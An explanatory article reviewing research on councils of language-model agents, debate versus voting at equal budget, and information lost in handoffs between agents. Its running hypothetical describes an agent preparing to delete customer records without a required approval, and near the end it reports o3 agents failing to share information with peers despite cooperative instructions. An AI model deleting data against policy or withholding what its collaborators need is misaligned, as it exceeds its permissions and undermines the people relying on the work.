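# When councils of AI agents beat a single agent, and what is lost when agents hand work to one another

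## What are a council of AI agents and a handoff between agents?

A council of AI agents is a group of language-model agents that work on the same question, read one another's answers and return one joint answer. In a handoff, one agent passes unfinished work or a finding to another. Developers build councils hoping that several agents will challenge bad reasoning and notice details that a single agent would miss. They build handoffs because a job can be too long for one agent, and because a company may want one agent to check a plan and another to carry it out. In practice, councils also involve handoffs, because someone has to tell the members what they are deciding and someone else has to act on the decision. Both times, the information is passed on as text that may leave things out.

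### Tokens, context and the record

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. In English, 100 tokens are about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Providers commonly charge by the token. Reasoning models work through a problem in text the user does not see before they answer, and OpenAI charges for those tokens as output too.

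A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of earlier actions. Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can work with at once. A model can use information from outside its context only if it learned that information in training or can fetch it. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore have different information about a job.

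Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model gets a goal, chooses an action such as a web search or a database command, reads the result, and chooses again until it has finished. The full history of instructions, actions, results and messages is the agent's record. The record fits into the context at the start of a job, but it may outgrow it later. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of long programming and research tasks in which runs average several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can hold.

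In a hypothetical case, a company gives an agent access to its database and asks it to free up storage. The agent finds an old table of customer records that no program seems to use, and it prepares the command to delete it. The company's rules forbid deleting customer data without approval from the data owner, the employee responsible for that table. A reviewer, here a second agent with access to the rules and the approvals on file, checks the plan and finds that the approval is missing because nobody has asked for it. The approval is a binding condition, a requirement that must be met before an action is allowed. In the meantime, the agent can leave the table alone and write to the owner. So far, only the reviewer's record contains the finding.

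### A council, step by step

Suppose the company puts the matter to a council of three agents. The question is whether the first agent may delete the table now.

Each council member first receives a brief, a text about the case. The members did none of the work that led up to the question, so they know about that work only what the brief contains and what they can look up with their own tools. Each member then answers alone, in its own context, and gives reasons. Next, the software that runs the council copies the other members' answers into each member's context and asks for a new answer. A member can keep its view, change it or adopt another member's. This can repeat for as many rounds as the designer allows, and then an aggregator turns the last answers into one verdict.

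Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the procedure down exactly. Call member i's first, independent answer to the question g_i(0). In every later round t the member produces

g_i(t) ~ model_i( question, g_i(t−1), all g_j(t−1) with j ≠ i )

The sign ~ means that the model picks its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different answers. Each member's new answer depends on the question, its own previous answer and the other members' previous answers. After the last round, the council returns the answer that most members give. If the answers are too long to fit into the context, Wynn and colleagues have a model summarise them, and the members read the summary of each other's reasons before revising. A council makes many more model calls than a single agent answering once, for example nine calls when three agents each answer once and revise twice.

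This kind of debate among language models goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Du, Li and colleagues took inspiration from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* and mostly ran three copies of a ChatGPT model for two rounds. The word "debate" had an older use in AI safety, which Wynn and colleagues trace to 2018 work by Irving and others. In that version, the debaters argue in front of a judge, who tries to expose hidden contradictions in their claims.

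In one example from Du and colleagues, two agents work out how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595, and one agent gets this on its first try. The other sets up its equation wrongly and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, it accepts the number of rubies but miscalculates the emeralds and answers 560. After one more exchange, both agents answer 595. The example is hand-picked, and nothing in the procedure favours the right answer, so the same exchange could have led the correct agent to adopt the other's mistake.

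The members of a council may disagree, so it needs a way to settle on one answer. The aggregator may be a fixed rule, like the majority vote above. Some designers instead use a judge, a model that picks one of the answers, or a chair, a model that reads all the answers and writes a new one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used a chair in LLM Council, a small program he published in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reprints his description, in which the models answer, they "review and rank each other's work", and a "Chairman LLM" produces the final response.

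Model Council, a feature of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, is a comparison tool rather than a council in this sense. A GPT agent and a Claude agent research the same question at the same time, and the user gets both full reports with a summary of where they agree and differ. Microsoft does not describe the agents as reading each other's reports, and the user chooses between the two reports.

### Who reads whose answer

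Many arrangements that run a model several times on one question look alike from the outside. To tell them apart, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, defines a thread as a sequence of model calls in which each call reads only the task and the thread's earlier output. If no call reads another thread's output and a fixed rule produces the final answer, the agents have not communicated, however many there were. An agent that repeatedly reviews its own answer is not communicating either, because it reads only its own thread.

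A vote involves no communication in this sense. Several agents, running on the same model or different ones, answer independently, and a rule such as majority determines the result. Self-consistency is a vote among answers from one model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering. Models had usually taken the most probable next word at every step, which produces one line of reasoning. Self-consistency instead samples each word partly at random, collects several lines of reasoning, and keeps the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The method needs answers that a program can count, such as a number, a letter, or yes and no, so it can't choose among ten different essays.

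If the customer table were put to such a vote, seven runs might answer yes while three answer no because they noticed that an approval was missing. The vote would return yes, and none of the seven would read the objection. In a debate, all seven would read it, though they might still persuade the three to drop it.

In a mixture-of-agents, answers pass in one direction only. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the models into proposers, which answer the question, and aggregators, which read the question and the proposers' answers together and write a fresh answer. The aggregator is told that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect and that it should not simply copy them. The smallest version has a few proposers and one aggregator. The paper's standard version has three layers: six models answer the question, the same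 six each read all six answers and write new ones, and a single model writes the final answer. The middle layer resembles a round of debate, except that each model is asked to combine a list of answers into one good answer instead of defending or giving up its own.

In all of these, every agent gets the same question. A team that divides a job gives each agent a different part. Anthropic describes a lead agent that holds the overall plan and gives sub-agents narrower tasks. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its search and then report back in one or two thousand. For the customer table, one sub-agent could look for programs that still use the data, another could check the backups, and a third could read the rules on deletion. Each would answer a different question, so none of their reports would be a second opinion on another. The two arrangements can be combined, for example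 by having a lead agent collect the reports and then ask a council whether they justify the deletion.

### What passes in a handoff

A sub-agent's report is a handoff, and so is one agent taking over a task that another stopped partway through. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) studies the second case in programming. It calls the agent that starts the task the predecessor and the agent that resumes it the successor. The successor always gets the project's files as the predecessor left them. These files contain the predecessor's changes, but not the reasons for them, the failed attempts or the test results, unless someone wrote those down.

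An agent can give its successor the missing history by passing on the full record of every command, result, dead end and message. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes this as the default. The new agent sees the entire earlier conversation unless the developer adds a filter to remove some of it. A full record omits nothing the predecessor saw or did, but it is long and wasn't written for the successor.

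The alternative is a brief written for the receiving agent. It can be a prose summary, where the writer decides what to include, or a structured brief with fixed fields. KC and Budathoki's structured brief has fields for the changed files, the evidence from tests, the remaining uncertainty, the risk of having to undo the changes, and the checks still to run. A program fills in some of these from the logs, and the previous agent writes the rest. OpenAI supports a much smaller version, in which a developer can require an agent to give a reason whenever it passes a case to another agent.

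An agent can also hand work to itself. When the context window is nearly full, the software asks the model to summarise the work so far, then discards the old context and starts a new one from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and Salle and colleagues say it is usually triggered when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool results, and the new context also includes the five files the agent opened most recently. The model is the same and a user may hardly notice the break, but compaction counts as a handoff because the agent now knows only what the summary and files contain about its earlier work.

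### The handoffs at the entrance and exit of a council

A council's first handoff is from whoever did the earlier work to the members. The reviewer of the customer table knows that the approval is missing, but the council's three members won't know unless somebody tells them. Suppose the brief describes an old table that no program uses and asks whether it is safe to delete. The members may discuss backups and dependencies for several rounds and agree, with good reasons, that it is safe, without the approval ever coming up. A member with access to the company's rules might think to check whether the deletion needs approval. Otherwise the outcome depends on the brief, which was written before the discussion began.

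Suppose the brief did include the finding, and the members conclude that the deletion must wait for the data owner. The first agent is the one that does the deleting, and it took no part in the discussion, so the verdict has to reach it as text. This is the handoff at the exit. The first agent might receive the whole transcript, including early arguments for deletion that members later withdrew, or it might receive two sentences from the chair, which may or may not make clear that the data owner has to approve the deletion first.

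*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar chain in its experiments, but without a council in the middle. A reviewer that can see everything identifies an unmet requirement, and a model writes a handoff. A separate executor agent then chooses from a list of possible actions, using the handoff and the task's goal but without access to the full policy record. In one case, the task is to send a summary to an outside vendor before a deadline, but the required security review has not approved it. The company's permissions stay the same from the reviewer to the executor, and only the text passed between them varies.

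The owner of the customer table may take a day to reply. If the first agent works on other tables in the meantime, it may reach its context limit and compact its record into a summary for itself. The council's verdict could be lost in this additional summary.

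## Does a council beat one agent that is given the same budget?

If the three members of the customer-table council each answer once and revise once, the software calls the model six times. Comparing their verdict with one quick answer from one agent is misleading, because the council also made more attempts and did more reasoning. The only feature specific to a council is that its members read one another's work. The company could get the extra attempts by taking a vote among independent answers, and the extra reasoning by letting one agent think for longer.

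An experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how misleading it can be to compare a debate with a single answer. It used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. A single answer from the model was right 40.8 per cent of the time. Five copies of the model debating for three rounds reached 56.7 per cent, about 16 points higher, but a vote among 16 independent answers reached 58.1 per cent and used fewer tokens than the debate. Formatting problems also lowered the single-answer score. In 16 per cent of the single calls, the program found no readable answer and counted the question as wrong, compared with 4 per cent of the calls in the debate.

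### What "the same budget" can mean

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison should record for both sides:

- thinking tokens, the text that models produce while they reason
- total tokens, meaning everything the models read and write across all calls
- money
- time, either added up over all calls or as the user experiences it when calls run in parallel
- independent samples, the number of separate attempts that go into the final answer
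- calls to outside tools, such as a search engine or a program that tests the answer

Two systems can be equal on one of these and far apart on another. Five agents running in parallel may answer almost as fast as one but cost five times as much. No experiment can equalise all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see any results, and they shouldn't add them up into one score.

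The budgets don't always have to be equal. If a single agent or a vote uses no more of a given resource than the council and does at least as well, the council had no advantage on that resource. To credit the council with a gain, the researcher has to compare it with an alternative that used at least as much. The researcher can run one check without any new calls, by taking a vote among the members' answers from before the discussion and comparing the result with the council's final answer. If the vote is as accurate, the discussion used more compute without improving accuracy.

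### How many independent answers a debate costs

To find a fair rival for a debate, it helps to express the debate's cost in independent answers. Suppose that one answer costs c + ℓ tokens, where c is the length of the prompt and ℓ the length of the answer. A debate has K agents and T rounds, and the first, independent answers count as round one. That makes KT calls, each of which costs at least c + ℓ. From the second round on, each of the K agents also reads the K − 1 answers that the others gave in the previous round. Over the whole debate, this adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens of reading. Dividing the total by the cost of one answer gives the formula in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi:

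k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, with r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

Here k is the number of independent samples that cost as many tokens as the debate, and r is the share of a sample's tokens that belongs to the answer. If prompt and answer are equally long, r is 0.5. The customer-table council, with three agents and two rounds, then costs

k = 3·2 + 1·3·2·0.5 = 6 + 3 = 9

samples. Three of the nine pay for reading. The company could spend the same tokens on a vote among nine independent answers. With five agents and three rounds, the formula gives 15 + 40r, or 35 samples at the same r.

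The formula applies when members read only the latest answers. If the software repeats the whole transcript in every round, the number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of rounds. The formula also counts tokens read and tokens written equally, although providers may price them differently. Measuring the tokens is therefore safer than guessing r. The five-agent debate on MMLU-Pro used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 samples.

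At equal tokens, the debate scored 1.5 points below the vote. The 95 per cent interval runs from 6.5 points behind to 3.5 points ahead, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better, but a large advantage for debate is unlikely. That vote had only 16 samples. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extended the pool to 24 to match all the tokens the debate used, the gap grew to 2.6 points and the interval still included zero. The result was clearer for a mixture-of-agents, which scored 50.8 per cent, 7.2 points behind a vote with the same token budget. The interval there runs from 11.8 to 2.8 points behind.

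The experiment also included a placebo debate, in which members read answers to other questions rather than their own, and it still scored 55.0 per cent. Reading relevant arguments therefore made a difference of 1.7 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in a test of 250 questions. Most of the debate's apparent gain over a single answer came from the final vote. Stopping after the first round and counting the answers would have used 78 per cent fewer tokens and lowered the score by 0.8 points. Discussion also made agreement a less reliable sign that an answer was right. After three rounds, all five members agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers.

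### What remains of the published gains

Because one small model on one test is weak evidence, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also went through the tables of nine published studies, which contain 516 multi-agent set-ups. Of these, 318 can be compared with both a single pass and several samples from a single agent. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of the 318, but in 53 of those 123 it only matched or lost to the several samples. In Choi and colleagues' results, for example, debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single pass but 3.1 points lower than a vote among five answers. Only 15 of the 53 advantages over a single pass had been clearly larger than chance would produce.

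Across all comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate. They trailed by 5.1 points against sampled baselines whose budgets the studies hadn't matched, but by only 1.2 points where a study held a resource equal. The 1.2-point figure comes from just two studies, one on questions that require several linked facts and the other, by Kim and colleagues, on tasks with tools.

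These averages cover only nine studies and can't represent the whole literature. Six of the nine were designed as sceptical audits, and a single paper supplies 180 of the 516 set-ups. Without that paper, the mean difference shrinks to −0.029. Under the audit's statistical model, a new study could plausibly find either a loss or a gain. Still, the choice of baseline clearly matters. In the paper that introduced it, one method in the collection beat the baselines its developers had chosen by 8.9 points, but in a later audit it was 2.4 points behind.

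### One long line of reasoning against a divided budget

Instead of voting, a single agent can spend its whole budget on one line of reasoning, as Tran and Kiela (2026) had it do in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They used four models that can reason before they answer: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two datasets in which the answer depends on linking several facts, and they used only the four-link questions from MuSiQue. They capped the thinking tokens at six levels between 100 and 10,000. A single agent received the full amount, while the agents in a group shared it.

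The groups followed five designs. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into ordered steps and each agent passes its result to the next. In the subtask design, a planner splits the question into smaller ones that agents solve at the same time. The parallel-roles design gives the full question to two solvers, a fact collector, and a sceptic. In the debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The sequential and subtask designs divide the question, so they are teams rather than councils. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

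| Thinking-token cap | One agent | Debate | Parallel roles | Ensemble | Sequential | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 28.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 39.9 |

With a cap of 100 tokens, most of the councils beat the single agent, but neither side had room for useful reasoning. At every higher cap, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Its lead nearly vanished at 10,000 tokens, where more thinking helped it little. The way the budget was set also favored the councils. The cap didn't count prompts or final answers, so agents could read one another's answers without using any of their budget. Systems could also use fewer tokens than the cap allowed. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer than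 300 thinking tokens when it worked alone and roughly 500 in the sequential design.

Debate was the strongest of the five designs overall, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue it scored three to five points above the single agent at every cap. Tran and Kiela suspect that Gemini stops thinking too early when it gets only one call. Telling the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering closed part of the gap. At a cap of 5,000 tokens, for example, it reached 45.5 per cent, against 47.0 for debate. Debate may therefore help partly by making the model keep thinking, which a better instruction can do more simply.

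Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Call the correct answer Y, everything the single agent can read C, and the messages that a group produces from C simply M. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from a text can't reveal more about the answer than the text does. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and then follow the same rule for turning them into an answer. The best possible predictor that reads C therefore makes no more errors than the best possible predictor that reads only M.

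This argument fits the sequential design, where later agents rely on what earlier agents pass on, but it is weaker against councils that debate. A debater still has the question and need not lose any information by also reading another agent's answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that such messages add no information when every agent starts from the same material, but notes that this doesn't settle whether debate or voting makes better use of the same tokens. Both theorems assume ideal readers, but real models often overlook things in their context.

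That gap between ideal and real readers led Tran and Kiela to test damaged contexts, where they found an exception. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B on MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30 per cent of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 70 per cent, the sequential design was clearly better, and it was also ahead when they masked 70 per cent of the tokens. Splitting the work into steps seems to help when a single agent can no longer separate useful text from noise. But the exception is narrow. When the researchers deleted tokens instead, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level. It also stayed ahead at every level when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to what an agent meets in practice. They tested only the sequential design this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether a debate would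 cope better with a bad context.

### The price of reading one another's answers

The thinking-token cap left out what the members read. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), Nguyen, Gupta and Le examined the opposite case, in which each agent has a fixed window of W tokens and must fit both its reading and its reasoning into it. If the question takes q tokens, fixed instructions take c, and each message from another agent takes m, then a member of a council of n agents has

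g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for its own reasoning. Suppose that the window holds 2,500 tokens, the question and instructions take 300, and each message takes 400. An agent in a vote has 2,200 tokens to think with. An agent in a five-member debate has 600, which may be too few to finish a calculation.

Reading may still be worth it if the other answers are useful enough. Let p be the accuracy an agent would reach with unlimited room, and let φ(g) be the fraction of that accuracy it reaches with g tokens. If reading raises the agent's ceiling by Δp, then with the same number of agents a debate can beat a vote only when

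Δp · φ(g_debate) > p · [φ(g_vote) − φ(g_debate)]

The left side is the benefit of reading, and the right side is the accuracy that the agent loses by thinking less. Suppose an agent has an accuracy ceiling of 80 per cent, and reaches 95 per cent of its ceiling with the full window but only 70 per cent after reading. Reading would have to raise the ceiling by more than 28 points, to above 100 per cent, so debate can't win. In a much larger window, the two fractions might be 99 and 98 per cent, and raising the ceiling by about one point would be enough.

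Nguyen and colleagues tested this with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions. A vote among independent answers matched or beat debate in 93 per cent of 980 combinations of window and group size. The vote was significantly better in 57 per cent of the combinations and debate in 0.5 per cent, with no significant difference in the rest. In a window of 1,200 tokens, the vote led by 42 points, or by 14 points after excluding debates that left only the minimum room for an answer. At 6,000 tokens, the lead was less than one point. The researchers also directly measured whether reading another agent's answer raised the ceiling on a model's performance, and found small effects in both directions.

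Windows of a few thousand tokens are tiny by commercial standards, and in this experiment debate and voting did about equally well in a large window. The space that reading takes up could matter again when members must read a long record of commands and results, which can fill even a large window. Even when the window has plenty of room, the tokens still cost money.

### When answers cannot be counted

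Some outputs, such as a migration plan, can't be tallied as votes. For these, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a longer discussion with the smallest setup that involves reading other agents' work. In that setup, several agents write drafts independently, then one more call reads all the drafts and selects or combines them.

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) made nearly this comparison on 270 questions. Five inexpensive models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each wrote a draft. In the baseline, the stronger GPT-4o read the five drafts and picked the best. In the debate, a separate agent defended each draft with an opening statement, rebuttals and a closing argument, and then GPT-4o chose a winner. The baseline won 82.5 per cent of the time and the debate 13.8 per cent, although the debate used 15,884 tokens per question and the baseline 6,400.

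The margin is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o also judged which protocol had won, so it was grading drafts that it had picked as the best. When Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated the judging, it agreed with 68.4 per cent of GPT-4o's verdicts. The win rates of all four protocols add up to about 100, which suggests that the four competed for the same wins and that 82.5 and 13.8 don't come from a head-to-head comparison. The baseline is close to a very small council, because it draws on a pool of five models and a capable reader. Beating it is much harder than beating one model's first answer.

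The experiment is evidence against a popular design in which agents defend drafts to a model that chooses between them. When a capable model could compare the drafts side by side, hearing the agents' arguments didn't improve its choices on either easy or hard questions, at least by its own later judgement. But the defenders never rewrote their drafts, so we can't tell from this experiment whether council members would have corrected one another's errors.

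### A study in which councils come out ahead

The best evidence for councils in these comparisons comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, presented at the ACL 2026 Student Research Workshop. They objected that earlier comparisons had tested debate in only one setting, often three agents and two rounds, and so might have missed the settings where it works best. They ran 34 configurations of voting, debate, mixture-of-agents and self-refinement, where one agent repeatedly reviews its own answer. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. They measured compute by estimated running time, based on the arithmetic a model performs and the time needed to move its weights out of memory.

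A single answer was right 64.3 per cent of the time. Each method could use up to about 20 times the compute of that answer. Within that limit, the best self-consistency vote, with ten samples, reached 68.7 per cent. The best debate, with four agents and two rounds, reached 70.0 per cent, and the best mixture-of-agents, with five models in four layers (16 calls), reached 71.4 per cent. These three settings use different amounts of compute, so "equal compute" here means a shared ceiling. A larger vote would probably not have caught up, however, because its accuracy stopped rising at around ten samples, while the mixture-of-agents kept improving up to five models and four layers.

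The differences are small for a test of this size, where each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points. Wunderlich and colleagues argue that the pattern matters more than any single result. Neighbouring settings gave similar results, and mixtures with one more model than layers were usually among the most efficient choices, including on BBH, a second reasoning benchmark, and with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

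Picking the best setting after seeing the scores also tends to inflate the result, because the winner is often a good design that had good luck. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated 20 multi-agent designs with no real advantage. On average, the design that did best on 100 development questions scored almost seven points higher on them than it did later. With 1,000 questions the error should be roughly a third of that, about two points, which is still as large as the differences at issue. Every method in the ACL study could benefit from such luck, but debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings to vary, while a vote has only one. Testing the chosen settings on new questions would show how much of the lead is real, though luck alone would not explain why so many neighbouring settings gave results in the same direction.

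### Why the studies disagree

The benchmark can't be the whole explanation. The experiments by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and by Wunderlich and colleagues both used MMLU-Pro and models from the Llama 3.1 family, yet mixture-of-agents finished 7.2 points behind the vote in one and 2.7 points ahead in the other. Model size could explain the difference, since a small model may be worse at combining answers, but mixture-of-agents also did well with the 8B model in the ACL study, which is some evidence against this.

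The two experiments also measured the budget differently. A model can process the text it reads in parallel, but it has to write one token at a time. An estimate of running time should therefore give reading less weight than a token count does, and mixtures and debates do a lot of reading. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi fixed one mixture in advance, with five first answers, five rewritten ones and a final answer, while Wunderlich and colleagues searched for the most efficient combination and found it at a different ratio of models to layers. Their result shows how good a well-tuned council can be, whereas the fixed design is closer to what a developer gets without tuning.

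The shared context window explains why Nguyen and colleagues found large losses for debate, and they note that the ACL study gave each agent its own context. But removing the burden of reading only brings debate level with a vote. To do better than a vote, the members must also gain something from what they read, and the direct measurements found no reliable gain. Those measurements covered models of at most 12 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a 70-billion-parameter model would gain more from its peers' answers.

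Whether a model was trained for long reasoning may matter more than its size. The ACL study used models without this training. When one of them repeatedly reviewed its own answer, it did worse than with a single attempt, so a lone agent could hardly use a larger budget except by voting. The models in Tran and Kiela's experiment can use at least a few hundred extra tokens to improve an answer within one line of reasoning. If this difference explains the disagreement, councils should do worse relative to single agents as models become better at reasoning alone. None of the experiments tests this directly by running the same council with both kinds of model, and Wunderlich and colleagues leave the question for future work.

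Hard questions benefit more than easy ones from a bigger budget, but not necessarily from discussion. In the ACL study, a budget 15 to 20 times as large raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy questions and 9.0 points on hard ones. Those gains are averaged over all the methods, including voting, so they don't isolate the effect of discussion. On a test made up of hard questions, almost any method with a large budget will look good beside a single answer.

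A vote is the safer default for a developer who has one model and answers that can be counted. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend it for budgets up to three times the cost of a single answer and prefer mixture-of-agents only above that. They also tested spending the money on a better model. A single answer from Llama 3.1 70B was right 64.3 per cent of the time, while no arrangements of the 8B model reached 53 per cent, even those that cost more to run than the 70B model.

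## What must the members differ in for a council to know more than one agent?

In most of the equal-budget comparisons, a vote did about as well as a discussion. To do better, a discussion has to supply something that more attempts by one agent would not. One member may know a fact that the others don't, for instance because only that member can open the file of approvals. Or the members may know the same facts but make different mistakes, so that one catches an error the others missed. Developers can make members' knowledge differ by giving them different documents or tools. Making their mistakes differ is harder, and developers usually try to do it with different instructions or models.

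### When talk adds no information

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states exactly when discussion can't add information. Call the correct answer Y, the material that every member receives S, and the material that only member i receives X_i. For a council of K members, suppose that

I(Y; X_1, ..., X_K | S) = 0

The left side measures how much all the private material together would reveal about the answer to someone who already has S. If it is zero, nothing the members write to one another reveals more about the answer than S does. This happens when every member gets the same brief and nothing else, or when their private material is irrelevant to the question.

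The proof applies the data processing inequality to the discussion. A member makes each message from its own material, the earlier messages and random choices unrelated to the answer. The transcript therefore depends only on S, the private material and those random choices, so if the private material adds no information about the answer beyond S, neither does the transcript.

The condition applies to the private material as a whole, because facts that are useless separately can be decisive together. Suppose three members each see the result of one fair coin flip, written as 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A member who knows only one or two of the bits can only guess, because the missing bits still decide whether the count is odd or even. A member who knows all three can work out the answer. If only two members report their bits, a chair with no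 bit of its own learns nothing about the answer from the transcript.

The proposition assumes an ideal reader, so real models with the same brief may still gain from discussing it, because discussion applies more computation to it. The proposition also assumes that no new evidence arrives during the discussion, which is false if a member runs a test or opens a file. Private information helps the council only if the member who has it mentions it and the others understand what it means for the question.

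### Groups that have the facts and miss the answer

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether groups pool what their members know separately. In a hidden-profile task, everyone knows some of the facts, and each member also knows something the others don't. The common facts favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by combining their private facts. *Consilience* (2026) traces the design to Stasser and Titus (1985) and cites a meta-analysis from 2012. In those studies, human groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone already knew, and they found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

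Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave such tasks to language models. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and is reached by a bridge, that East Town has shelter and is reached by a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy, with a mudslide on its walking trails. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill and its driveway. No agent is told that the others have different information.

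On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8 per cent of the time before discussion and 23.3 per cent afterwards. The same model reached 73.3 per cent when it had all the facts from the start. People showed the same pattern less severely, improving from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent through discussion, against 60.4 per cent with full information. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1 per cent, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. The best group, of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1 per cent. Most of the tasks came from a generator that kept only those GPT-4.1 nearly always failed with partial information and nearly always solved with all of it. This selection accounts for the low scores before discussion, but it doesn't explain why the groups failed to recover through discussion.

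Li and colleagues then found that the agents failed because they rarely shared what they knew. When each agent had to disclose everything it knew in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent, which showed that the agents could reason well from the facts once they had them. Telling the agents in the prompt to share all information helped less, bringing GPT-4.1 to only 46.7 per cent on the three original tasks. A fixed procedure worked better. For two rounds, every agent had to state one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then each agent summarised the evidence and voted. Three models using this procedure reached between 73 and 80 per cent on the 18 tasks.

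Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile test gave a worse result with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Five agents chose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right candidate. The debate was right in 18.2 per cent of 200 cases. A vote among agents with the same partial views would have been right in an estimated 10.9 per cent, and a vote with 30 calls, which used about as many tokens as the debate, was right in only 1 per cent. Discussion seems to have worked when compared with a vote alone.

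Yet choosing a candidate at random would have been right 25 per cent of the time. A placebo debate, in which the members read messages about other cases, reached 24.8 per cent. The vote did so badly because the shared criteria led almost every member to favour the decoy, so adding votes made a majority for the decoy more likely. The irrelevant messages seem to have helped by making members less likely to choose it. In the real debate, all five agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6 per cent of the cases. A single call given all the criteria was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used.

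A developer who can put all the facts into one agent's context should usually do that. Dividing the facts among a council's members makes sense when they are too long for one context, or when access rules separate them, for example when one member may read the customer database and another the personnel files. In either case, the council needs a procedure that brings out a decisive fact and lets it settle the matter, even if only one member had it.

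### Agents that keep what others need

Members of a hidden-profile group can be excused for not sharing what only they know, because nobody has told them that the others lack it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that excuse by dividing 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model and publishing a directory of who had which piece. Each agent always had two tasks, needed four particular pieces for each, and could ask any holder for them. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that always asks, always answers and submits finished work at once completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

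OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of that number, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 per cent. Across the eight models, general ability didn't predict the result. To find the cause, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could ask for the right pieces and finish the work. When software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them, the group reached 15 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded 90 per cent.

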